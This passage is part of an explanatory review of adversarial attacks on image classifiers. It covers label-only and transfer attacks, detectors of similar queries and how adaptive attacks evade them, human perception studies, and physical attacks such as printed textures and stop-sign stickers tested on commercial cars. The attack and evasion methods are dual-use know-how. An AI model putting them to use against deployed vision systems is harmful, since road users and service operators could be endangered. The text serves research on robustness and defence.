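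Random search never computes a gradient, so a masked gradient can't mislead it, but it does need scores that change when the input changes. In the three-pixel classifier with its scores multiplied by 100, the probability of "blank" stays at zero until the strip is almost at the boundary, so an attacker who receives only probabilities learns no more than one who receives only labels. Defenders can also round the scores, add noise to them or hide them.

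### Following the boundary with labels alone

Small changes to the original photograph rarely alter its label, so label-only attacks start with an image that the classifier already gets wrong and bring it closer to the original. For a targeted attack, the starting image can be any picture of the target class.

The Boundary Attack builds a perturbation with a random walk. At each step it makes a small random move that keeps the distance to the original image about the same, then a small move towards the original. If the classifier still gives the wrong label, the attack keeps the new image. If not, it goes back and tries again. Most of the walk runs along the decision boundary, and many of the queries test moves that fail.

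HopSkipJump uses the labels to work out which way the boundary faces. It first finds a point on the boundary by halving the line between the starting image and the original, much as Lowd and Meek's attacker did with spam. From there it tries n small random changes uᵢ and computes

g = (1/n) · Σᵢ φᵢuᵢ,

where φᵢ is 1 if the classifier is fooled and −1 if it isn't. A single answer gives only a sign, but the average over many random changes points away from the correct class. The attack steps in that direction, then searches back towards the original for the boundary.

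To disguise the strip (100, 130, 100), which the three-pixel classifier labels "bar", the attacker starts from (130, 100, 130), which it labels "blank". The line between the two strips meets the boundary at (102.5, 127.5, 102.5), an L2 change of 4.33 from the original. By testing enough random changes from that point, the attacker finds that the best direction is (1, −2, 1). A step in that direction leads to (103.5, 125.5, 103.5), and the line from there to the original meets the boundary at a change of 4.18. Another round reduces the change to 4.12. The smallest possible change is 4.08, so the attacker gets close without seeing a score.

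Label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026). They are much less effective when capped at 1,000. Djilani and colleagues gave that many to SignFlip, which randomly reverses the direction of a few pixel changes at a time, and it fooled the undefended network less than 40% of the time at 4/255.

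### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

With a surrogate, an attacker can compute perturbations at no cost in queries and send only the finished image to the target. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues showed how to train one on the target's own labels, and used it to attack classifiers hosted by online services. Their procedure works like this:

1. Collect a small set of images of the kind the target classifies.
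2. Query the target and record its label for each one.
3. Train the surrogate on the images and these labels.
4. Make a new image from each old one, x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F(x)), where F is the surrogate's output for the label the target gave and λ sets the size of the step.
5. Add the new images to the set and go back to the second step.

The fourth step chooses images for which the surrogate's output should change quickly. The target's labels for these images reveal errors in the surrogate's decision boundary much faster than labels for random photographs would. The set doubles each round, so starting with 100 images and running six rounds takes 6,400 queries, far fewer than estimating one full gradient by finite differences would take. The attacker can then use the surrogate on any number of images.

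The surrogate doesn't need the same architecture as the target, as long as similar changes to an image fool both. But the attacker still needs suitable images to train it, and Lee and colleagues point out that training takes a lot of resources when the target was trained on a dataset as large as ImageNet. Anyone attacking an ordinary photograph classifier can download a public model instead. The attacker then queries the target only once, in the final attempt.

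### Why a perturbation works on another model

Suppose an attacker with an L2 budget of ε takes one step along the surrogate's gradient. If the target is nearly linear over that distance, its loss rises by about

ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. With cos θ = 1, the surrogate is as good as the target itself. In 150,528 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026. A surrogate with a cosine of only 0.1 therefore gives a tenth of the effect of a white-box step but almost 40 times the effect of random noise. Since the white-box step is often much larger than it needs to be, a tenth of it can be enough.

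According to Djilani and colleagues, Demontis and colleagues found in 2019 that transfer is more likely when the two models' gradients point in similar directions and when the loss is smooth. Smoothness matters because an attack with many steps climbs to a peak in the surrogate's loss. If the peak is narrow and jagged, the target probably doesn't have one in the same place.

Two separately trained networks may have similar gradients because both have learned the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. If a faint pattern helps to tell cats from dogs, both networks can learn it in training, and an attack that reverses the pattern will then fool both. This explanation fits Nakkiran's experiment, in which perturbations built to fool just one network hardly ever changed what a newly trained network predicted. If it is right, attacks built on a surrogate should transfer badly to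 a target that has learned to ignore such patterns.

Other researchers have explained transfer by similar decision boundaries, overlapping regions of adversarial examples, or the complexity of the surrogate model. Many of these explanations are compatible and describe the same similarity at different levels. Djilani and colleagues object, with some justification, that the evidence for most of them comes from simple attacks, large perturbation budgets and networks without a serious defence.

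### Getting more transfer out of a surrogate

PGD is a poor choice for transfer because it exploits every quirk of the surrogate. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent measurements of this, from more than a hundred transfer attacks run under the same conditions. The tests used 1,000 photographs in the ImageNet classes and an L∞ budget of 16/255, large enough that a viewer might notice the change. The surrogate was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, unless an attack required something else.

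The table shows the share of images that each network misclassified. The last column is the average for four vision transformers, which differ most from the surrogate because they process an image as a sequence of patches.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 12.3% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 22.8% |
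| Momentum, random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 71.0% | 40.5% |
| Momentum, four surrogates at once | 99.4% | also a surrogate | 54.4% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 81.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 94.8% |

Iterated FGSM is PGD without the random start. Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the attack's success on the surrogate but reduced it on the other models. Momentum helps the attack transfer because it smooths out changes of direction that are specific to the surrogate's gradient.

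Input augmentation makes a random change to the image before each gradient calculation, such as shrinking it slightly and padding the edges. A perturbation that works only when every pixel lines up exactly will fail on most of these versions, so the attack has to find one that depends less on precise alignment. People train classifiers on shifted and resized photographs for the same reason. Mixing in a little of another image also helps, as does shuffling or rotating parts of the picture.

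An ensemble attack uses several surrogates and adds up their losses. A perturbation that fools all of them has to exploit something they share, not just a peculiarity of one network. In Wang and colleagues' test, the success rate on transformers more than doubled when the number of surrogates rose from one to four, even though all four were convolutional.

The last two rows show newer methods, MEF and OPS. MEF looks for perturbations in flat regions of the loss, where small further changes don't undo the attack. OPS combines many image transformations with random changes to the perturbed image. On these undefended networks, an attacker using OPS with a different model trained for the same task does almost as well as one who has the target.

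Progress has been less steady than the number of papers suggests. Variance tuning, a 2021 method that averages gradients from nearby images, reached 46.7% on the four transformers, while the later AdaMSI-FGM reached 25.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to papers that left strong older attacks out of their comparisons. Some papers also evaluated attacks that transform the image by comparing them only with attacks that don't, although the two kinds can be combined.

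(The benchmark has a weakness of its own. Its "average" column includes the surrogates, which is why the averages in the table above leave them out. The basic ensemble attack has a published average of 66.8%, but four of the thirteen networks and defences in it are the very networks it was computed on.)

Transfer is harder when the attacker wants a particular wrong class, because the surrogate and target may both misclassify an image of a cat but assign it different wrong classes. With 300 steps instead of 10, L2T, an attack that learns which transformations to apply, produced the chosen class 73.7% of the time on the four transformers. L2T is a general-purpose attack, but it beat all four attacks designed for targeted use in the same table, the best of which reached 49.1%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attacks designed for targeted use generally do better.

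### Success rates depend on what the attacker may see

Suya and colleagues sorted the attacks they surveyed by whether the attacker can query the model, how much each answer reveals, and how much relevant data the attacker starts with. Two attacks can both be called "black-box" and differ on all three, which makes their success rates hard to compare.

Some services return scores for only the few most likely classes, and hardly anyone had designed attacks for this case. Suya and colleagues adapted methods that need all the scores and got the best results so far in this setting, but attacks that use only the label still did better. An attacker who sees the top scores also sees the label, so the task can't be harder than with the label alone. The gap shows that researchers had put far more work into label-only attacks, and a low success rate in a neglected setting is weak evidence that a service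 is safe.

Suya and colleagues also examined a paper that claimed to beat an earlier query attack. Only the newer method used surrogate models. When they let the earlier method use surrogates too, the claim no longer held.

Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps, which causes a similar problem because a step takes longer in some attacks than in others. Djilani and colleagues count 10 runs of the surrogate for ten steps of the momentum attack and 150 for ten steps of Admix, which blends in other images. Suya and colleagues argue for giving each attack the same amount of time instead, because real attackers care about time. Some of the faster attacks then run for more steps and succeed more often.

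### Black-box attacks on adversarially trained models

Most of these results are for undefended classifiers. Djilani and colleagues tested 13 attacks on two versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and one trained with the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's prediction.

The table includes two attacks that combine surrogates with queries. BASES computes perturbations on ten surrogates and adjusts each surrogate's weight after every answer from the target, using about 20 queries. TREMBA uses surrogates to train a network that produces perturbations, then uses about 4,000 queries to search over that network's inputs.

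| Attack | Ordinary, ε = 4/255 | Adversarially trained, ε = 4/255 | Ordinary, ε = 16/255 | Adversarially trained, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 57.8% | 1.5% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| Admix | 77.9% | 2.5% | 98.3% | 14.2% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 99.6% | 13.8% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 99.8% | 32.7% |

The most successful attack on the adversarially trained model at 4/255 was Square Attack, at 16.1%. It doesn't use a surrogate, so it can't suffer from a bad one. (How much a larger budget would help it is unclear, because the paper gives 79% both as its success on the ordinary model and as its result with a budget of 16/255 and twice the queries.)

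Djilani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can be a highly effective baseline for systems that people use over the internet. This holds for the attacks they ran, but those attacks missed some of the model's weaknesses. AutoAttack, which uses the model's gradients, succeeded 43.8% of the time on the same network with the same budget. A black-box attack could in principle match that rate by finding better directions, which are known to exist.

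The choice of surrogate accounts for part of the gap. The surrogates in the first experiment all had ordinary training, and Djilani and colleagues then repeated the attacks with robust ones. Against Swin-L, one of the most robust models available, the success rate of BASES rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. The success rate of Ghost, an attack that randomly varies a single surrogate to imitate an ensemble, rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. Against an undefended target, however, the success rate of BASES fell from 81.1% to 17.9%. The researchers also compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that robust targets' gradients aligned better with those of robust surrogates, even when the architectures were very different. The shared-features explanation predicts this, since the two kinds of training lead a network to use different patterns.

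An attacker therefore benefits from knowing or guessing how the target was trained. Publishing a robust model also gives attackers a better surrogate for other robust models, though a 12.6% success rate is still low.

One of the defences combines a robust network with an ordinary one to keep clean accuracy high. It ranked second of all the models in the study against AutoAttack, but it did worse against several transfer attacks than much older models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that perturbations from ordinary surrogates fool the ordinary network.

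In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, their momentum attack succeeds 40.6% of the time against an adversarially trained model at 16/255, four times the 10.5% in the table above. They tested a different model and counted every wrong answer, including those the model would have given without an attack. Even plain iterated FGSM, the attack that transfers worst, scores 39.7%, so most of the 40.6% is probably ordinary error and may not contradict the main result.

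The OPS result is harder to dismiss. OPS reached 60.9% against that model, and DRA, an attack that fine-tunes its surrogate first, reached 70.8%. When OPS aimed for a chosen class, where ordinary errors hardly ever count as successes, it still scored 45.2%, while none of the other eight attacks in that comparison scored above 0.2%. Oddly, OPS had lower targeted success on every undefended network except the surrogate, so the measurement needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Djilani and colleagues tested neither OPS nor DRA. If these results hold, plain adversarial training protects much less against transfer at large budgets than their study suggests.

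### Watching for runs of similar queries

An attack that uses queries may send a service thousands of slightly different versions of one photograph, which an ordinary customer probably wouldn't do. A defence called stateful detection stores earlier queries and looks for such runs.

An early detector compared each query only with others from the same account, so an attacker could avoid it by opening more accounts. Blacklight, the detector that most later work uses for comparison, keeps one record for all accounts. It rounds the pixel values coarsely to remove tiny changes, cuts the image into short stretches of pixels, and turns each stretch into a hash, a short code that is the same for identical stretches. If a new image shares enough codes with an earlier one, Blacklight flags it.

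Similar images don't always come from an attack, though. A security camera, for example, sends nearly the same picture all day. Lee and colleagues tested Blacklight on ImageNet with five attacks, mixing the attack queries with ordinary photographs and stills from cameras. With its standard settings, Blacklight caught 91% of the attack queries on average, but its false positive rate was 42%. When they tuned it to avoid false alarms, the false positive rate fell to zero, but Blacklight caught only 54% of the attack queries.

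Their own detector also tests the classifier's answers. An attack uses each answer to choose the next query, so the probability of the original class tends to drift downwards. In harmless similar queries, such as frames from a camera pointed at a car park, that probability should go up and down without a trend. The detector collects at least 15 similar queries and applies a standard statistical test for whether each probability depends on the ones before it. On ImageNet, its detection rate for attack queries rounded to 100%, with a false positive rate of 6%. It needed 45 queries on average to identify an attack, by which point most label-only attacks would barely have started.

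False alarms may still be a problem. The paper defines its false positive rate in one place as a share of harmless queries and in another as a share of flagged ones. Under the first definition, a service that receives a million harmless queries a day, in the same mix, would flag 60,000 of them. The assumption about cameras is also doubtful in some cases, since a car driving slowly towards the lens would produce a trend too.

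Detectors of this kind have a poor record against attackers who know about them. Comparing every pair of images in full would take too much computation, so the detectors use a quick approximation, and an adaptive attack looks for queries that the classifier treats as similar but the approximation does not. The OARS attack does this by probing the detector to learn how much queries must differ to avoid detection. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight with much less probing. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight never detected a randomised version of its label-only attack on ImageNet.

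Lee and colleagues respond by adding secret random values to the rounding, so that an attacker can't easily work out what will count as similar. They report that OARS then had to change its queries so much that it failed. But OARS predates their detector and targets only the similarity test. A stricter test would be an attack that also disguises the trend in the answers, which the detector uses to keep false alarms down.

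Even a perfect detector of similar queries would miss an attacker who doesn't send any. A transfer attack from a public model needs only one query, which submits the adversarial input. BASES needs about 20, fewer than the new detector needed on average to identify an attack on ImageNet. Monitoring queries can make it impractical to run the attacks that need the most of them, but a service's defense against transfer attacks depends on how robust its classifier is.

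## Do people really not notice the change?

Papers on adversarial examples often call a perturbation "imperceptible" without testing it on anyone. The word can mean that viewers can't tell the altered image from the original, that they may see the alteration but still recognise the object, or that the alteration doesn't affect their judgement. Coloured specks all over a photograph of a cat meet only the second of the first two definitions, because viewers can see the specks but still recognise the cat. The third definition is the hardest to check, because a change could make a few people in a hundred slightly less sure that the picture shows a cat without any of them being aware of it.

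Under the usual definition, an adversarial example only has to cause a mistake. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, and add that many people wrongly believe the change also has to be invisible.

### Why a norm is a poor measure of what people see

Suppose the left half of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image is black and the right half is white. If the edge between them moves sideways by one pixel, hardly anyone who saw the two images separately could tell them apart. But 672 colour values change from one extreme to the other. The L∞ norm of this change is 1, about 32 times the common budget of 8/255, and the L2 norm is 25.9, more than twice the largest possible within that budget.

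If an attacker brightens a 20-by-20-pixel square of plain blue sky in a photograph by 8 levels, the change is within the L∞ budget and its L2 norm is only 1.09. But a viewer may well notice it, because the square has sharp edges and the sky has no texture to hide them. Elsayed and colleagues observed something similar in dark parts of an image, where small changes can look larger.

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) argues that a change with a small norm can still alter what a picture seems to show, for example by removing a few important edges. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, built a database of people's ratings of adversarial images and concluded that the L0, L2 and L∞ norms do not correlate with human judgement.

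### Perceptual distance measures

Several measures are designed to match human perception more closely. The structural similarity index (SSIM), from 2004, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows in the two images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), from 2018, compares a neural network's activations, or internal responses, to each image. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains that LPIPS first scales the activations at each position to length 1. If two units respond with (3, 4) to the original and (4, 3) to the altered image, the scaled values are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the squared distance is 0.08. If they respond to the altered image with (6, 8) instead, the scaled values match the original's and the distance is zero. LPIPS then applies weights learned from a large set of human judgements to these differences and combines them across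 positions and layers.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* replaces the norm with LPIPS and allows the attacker any change that keeps this distance below ε. But LPIPS is itself a neural network, and an attacker can fool it too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) starts with two images, one of which is closer to a reference image according to both people and similarity metrics. After an imperceptible perturbation, the metrics often rate the other image as closer, while people's opinion stays the same.

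Some papers use such measures instead of asking people. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* calls perturbations of 2/255 imperceptible because their SSIM is above 0.985 and their peak signal-to-noise ratio is above 40 decibels. That ratio is 20·log₁₀(1/r), where r is the root-mean-square change on the 0-to-1 scale. If no value changes by more than 2/255, the ratio is at least 42.1 decibels, so every perturbation within that limit passes the 40-decibel threshold. Only the SSIM threshold tests anything beyond the limit itself. The bright square in the sky changes values by four times as much, and it also passes the 40-decibel threshold, with a ratio of about 51.

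### Can people spot an altered image?

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to say whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, one untouched and four perturbed with L∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People nearly always missed the smallest perturbations, but they noticed most of those at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

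These people had seen examples of perturbed images beforehand and could compare versions of the same photograph, so an unsuspecting viewer would probably notice less. Still, the experiment shows that 8/255, a convention many researchers use, isn't a threshold of visibility.

An attacker may not need to change an image that much. In the same paper, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 73.7% of clean bird photographs correctly, but only 0.15% under attack at 1/255. So the changes that fool an undefended classifier can be literally invisible. Adversarial training forces the attacker to make larger changes, which people are more likely to notice.

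Other attackers ignore the norm. They can try small rotations and shifts until the classifier makes a mistake. With 21 angles, seven horizontal shifts and seven vertical shifts, there are only 1,029 combinations to test. They can also change an object's texture or colours. One early attack, SemanticAdv, shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image without changing its brightness. Natural Color Fool recolours each region with colours that are realistic for that kind of object, so it might make a wall green but not a face. More recent attacks use diffusion models, a kind of image generator, to make small changes to a compressed description of the image and turn the result back into pixels.

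In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice such changes. They had 346 people each rate 50 untouched photographs and 50 altered by one of six attacks, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Three of the attacks changed colours and three used diffusion models.

Fazlija and colleagues required evidence that the two average ratings were within 0.2 points of each other. An ordinary statistical test checks whether the averages differ, and a small study could easily miss a real difference. Suppose the measured gap is 0.1. If the margin of error puts the true gap between 0.02 and 0.18, the attack passes, even though the difference is probably real. If the true gap could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5, the attack fails because the study can't rule out a large difference.

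All six attacks failed to go unnoticed. They targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which required larger changes to the images than an undefended network would have, so the same methods might be harder to spot against an easier target. In the first experiment, people rated even untouched photographs only 0.92 on average, so they were somewhat suspicious of everything.

Attackers can also hide a change by choosing where to put it. *IAP* (2025) describes an attack that confines the perturbation to a small patch and puts it where it is hard to see. In a test with 28 people who had a background in machine learning, participants correctly identified the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary patch attack. The score could fall below the 50% expected from guessing between two images because participants could also answer that both looked clean. They usually saw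 nothing suspicious, but some might have done better than chance if forced to choose.

### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Whether a change affects people's judgement is a separate question from whether they notice it. Elsayed and colleagues tested for an effect on judgement by giving people very little time with each image. They computed the perturbations on ten convolutional networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the image towards its edges, as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels, which is visible but doesn't stop a person with enough time from recognising the object.

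The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns, and had to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. As a control, some pictures had the same perturbation turned upside down. The upside-down perturbation had the same size and texture, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

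People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval), with a standardised effect size of 0.66, which is usually considered medium (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*).

People could have made more mistakes just because the perturbation covered up useful details. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed pictures that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", and made people choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the attacker's class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbation also biased them towards that class. The bias was significant only when they answered quickly.

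Covering up details probably still explains some of the extra errors. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the upside-down control.

### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used L∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. People saw two versions of the same picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In the table, "cat" stands for whichever class people were asked about. The bias is the percentage of choices that went to the version the networks favoured, minus 50 percentage points, averaged over the four budgets.

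| The two versions | People | Bias (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like to the networks, and the same cat made less so | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards a third class | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

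In the first design, people may have just picked the sharper image, and in the second, the unmirrored perturbation turned out to look more distorted. The third is the most convincing because the same pair of images appeared with both questions, and people's choices changed with the question. The questions were odd, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, but a preference for the sharper or cleaner image would have led to the same choice for both.

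Even a budget of 2 levels had a very small but reliable effect. In the third design, people's choices at that budget were consistent with the attack on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that hadn't been used to compute the perturbations. Guessing would give 50%, so the network's bias was about 18 times as large. When people only had to name the object, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. So the perturbations influence people, but rarely enough to change what they think the picture shows.

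Elsayed and colleagues, and later Veerabadran and colleagues, suggest that someone could use this to make a politician's photograph look less trustworthy. Neither group tested that, and people who are swayed in a forced choice between near-identical pictures may not change their opinion of a person.

### Perturbations from robust networks

The effect is far larger when the perturbation comes from an adversarially trained network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. With an L2 budget of 30, perturbations computed on a robust ResNet-50 stopped people from choosing the original animal about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations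 of the same size from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect, and the researchers estimated that random noise would have almost none either. Changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of robust and non-robust features. A robust network has learned not to rely on faint patterns, so an attack on it has to change larger structures that people also rely on, such as the outline of an ear.

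It also explains why the result doesn't contradict the 2% bias found by Veerabadran and colleagues. They used ordinary networks, whose perturbations had no measurable targeted effect in the nine-way test either. A bias of a few percentage points could easily go undetected when the right animal is among the options, and it shows up only when people choose between two versions of one picture.

A budget of 30, which Gaziv and colleagues call "low-norm", is small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs. But it allows an average change of about 20 levels in every value, and it is about two and a half times the largest L2 norm that 8/255 permits. If most viewers now see a cat, it is doubtful that the attack has fooled them, since it may have turned the dog into a picture of a cat. A budget that allows such a change is too large for the formal definition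 of an adversarial example.

How far apart people and machines are therefore depends on the machine. People needed about twice as large a perturbation as a second robust network to be misled equally often. For ordinary networks the gap is much wider. RisingAttacK needed an average L2 change of 0.61 to make an ordinary ResNet-50 choose a particular class, about a fiftieth of the budget at which people chose the target 60% of the time. (The tasks differ, so this is only a rough comparison.)

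### Do robust networks see what people see?

How often people agree with a network's label for an adversarial image can depend heavily on the answers they can choose from. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can predict the labels machines give to many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. When its experiments controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance.

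Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for images that robust classifiers and people classify differently. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that one robust classifier confidently chose one class and a second chose another. Sixty people then picked between the two classes, with ten judging each picture. On the pictures aimed at them, the four classifiers matched individual people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority answer among the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

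The first figure is less damning than it looks because the four rates had to average about 50%. Whichever class a person picked, one of the two classifiers agreed and the other didn't. A classifier that labeled the pictures as people do could still have scored around 86%, with the others falling below 50%, but none of the four came close to that.

The comparison with 17 other robust classifiers doesn't have this problem, because they played no part in making the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that classifiers with higher robust accuracy agreed with people more. The pictures were chosen to divide robust classifiers, so agreement on ordinary photographs is probably much higher. But the results limit what the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues can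 show, because a robust network can find changes that alter what people see and still draw the boundaries between classes in different places than people do.

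## Do the attacks work on deployed image systems and in the physical world?

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker edited an image file and gave it directly to the classifier. An attacker who wants to fool a camera has to change something in front of it, such as a road sign or a pair of glasses, and can't control the exact pixels it records. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) list the obstacles in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Distance, angle and light change as a car approaches a sign, and the camera may be dirty. The attacker can alter the sign but not the trees behind it, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. The change also has to be large enough for the camera to pick up. According to *The Outline of Deception* (2025), physical attacks typically need much larger perturbations than digital ones for this reason.

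Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that some printed adversarial images still fool a classifier when someone photographs them with a phone. But they photographed the prints almost straight on, and software used printed guide marks to straighten and crop each photograph. Other researchers later found that small changes in viewpoint often stopped such images from fooling a classifier.

### Optimising over random transformations

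The three-pixel strip shows why. The earlier three-level change, to (103, 127, 103), fools the classifier by only one point, with 24 for "bar" against 25 for "blank". If the camera records everything 10% brighter, the "bar" score rises to 26.4 and the attack fails. If the camera instead multiplies brightness by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, the three-level change works in 71% of photographs. A four-level change, to (104, 126, 104), works in all of them, because the "bar" score never rises above 24.2.

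Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into a general method, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a range of random transformations T, such as rotations and changes of light, and looks for the altered input x′ that maximises

E over t in T of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ].

The first term is the log of the probability that the classifier gives the target class after transformation t. The second is a penalty for visible change, weighted by λ. LAB encodes colours so that the distance between two of them roughly matches how different they look. E means the average over all the transformations. At each step, the attacker draws a random sample of transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and moves x′ in the average direction.

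For a solid object, x is its surface texture and t renders the object from a random angle. Once the angle and lighting are fixed, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the gradient with respect to the texture is easy to compute. For objects they meant to print, Athalye and colleagues allowed for any rotation, brightness from half to double, errors of up to 30% in each colour channel, and camera noise.

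Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a texture designed to make a standard ImageNet classifier answer "rifle", and a baseball with one designed to make it answer "espresso". They took 100 photographs of each object while moving around it. The classifier labelled 82% of the turtle photographs "rifle" and 2% correctly. It labelled 59% of the baseball photographs "espresso" and 10% correctly. It classified unaltered prints correctly every time.

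An attacker who has a classifier's weights can make an object that fools it from many angles. But the experiment covered only two printed objects and one classifier, and EOT guarantees nothing outside the range of transformations the attacker chose. A wider range generally requires a larger perturbation, as it did for the strip.

### Glasses, stickers and a toaster

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition system identify the wearer as someone else. They optimised each pattern over a set of photographs so that it would work on more than one picture. But Athalye and colleagues note that the photographs were all head-on portraits, and Eykholt and colleagues note that pose, distance and lighting varied little. These conditions favoured the attack, so the result is better evidence about a face scanner at a desk than about a camera over a street.

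Eykholt and colleagues designed black and white stickers for a stop sign to fool a classifier using images taken from a moving car. They optimised the stickers over real photographs taken from different distances and angles, and over artificially altered images. They first computed a perturbation for the whole sign, with a penalty for changing many pixels, and then placed the stickers where the changes were concentrated. They also penalised colours that a printer can't make. The stickers were easy to see but looked like graffiti, which most drivers ignore.

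The classifier classified the sign as the attackers' chosen class in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. But the researchers had built this classifier themselves and had its weights. It also received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a car must first use an object detector to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that standard detectors still recognised these signs. Eykholt and colleagues replied that detectors were outside the scope of their paper, and later extended the method to attack a detector.

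Brown and colleagues, in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), used EOT to design a printed sticker that works in any scene. When they put one on a table with other objects, a classifier labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker is conspicuous, and the attack is easier because the classifier must choose one label for the whole picture, whereas a detector labels each object separately. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposed putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead, which avoids altering each object but requires access to the camera.

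### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, with printed signs that consistently fooled one car. That didn't show how other cars would respond. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from best-selling US brands, all from the 2023 and 2024 model years, by trying to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from their recognition systems.

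They chose three published attacks that had already transferred between research models in the physical world: RP2, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, and two later methods, SIB and FTE. They computed each attack on two surrogate detectors. One car could recognise both kinds of sign and the others only one, so there were 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. They drove past each altered sign three times.

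| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two combinations that worked succeeded on all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. That car still recognised the altered speed limit signs. An attack that succeeds on every run against one function of one car can therefore fail in every other test.

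Three runs are too few to rule out that some of the other attacks work occasionally. An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. Wang and colleagues also had to reproduce the attacks because the original code wasn't public. On research models, their versions of RP2 and FTE performed almost the same as the originals, and their version of SIB did better. They ran all the tests on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph.

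### Systems that remember a sign

This may be partly because many of these systems store a sign once they have detected it. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they had passed that spot. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must therefore succeed every time the car could detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once.

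If an attack succeeds with probability f at each of m separate chances, the probabilities are

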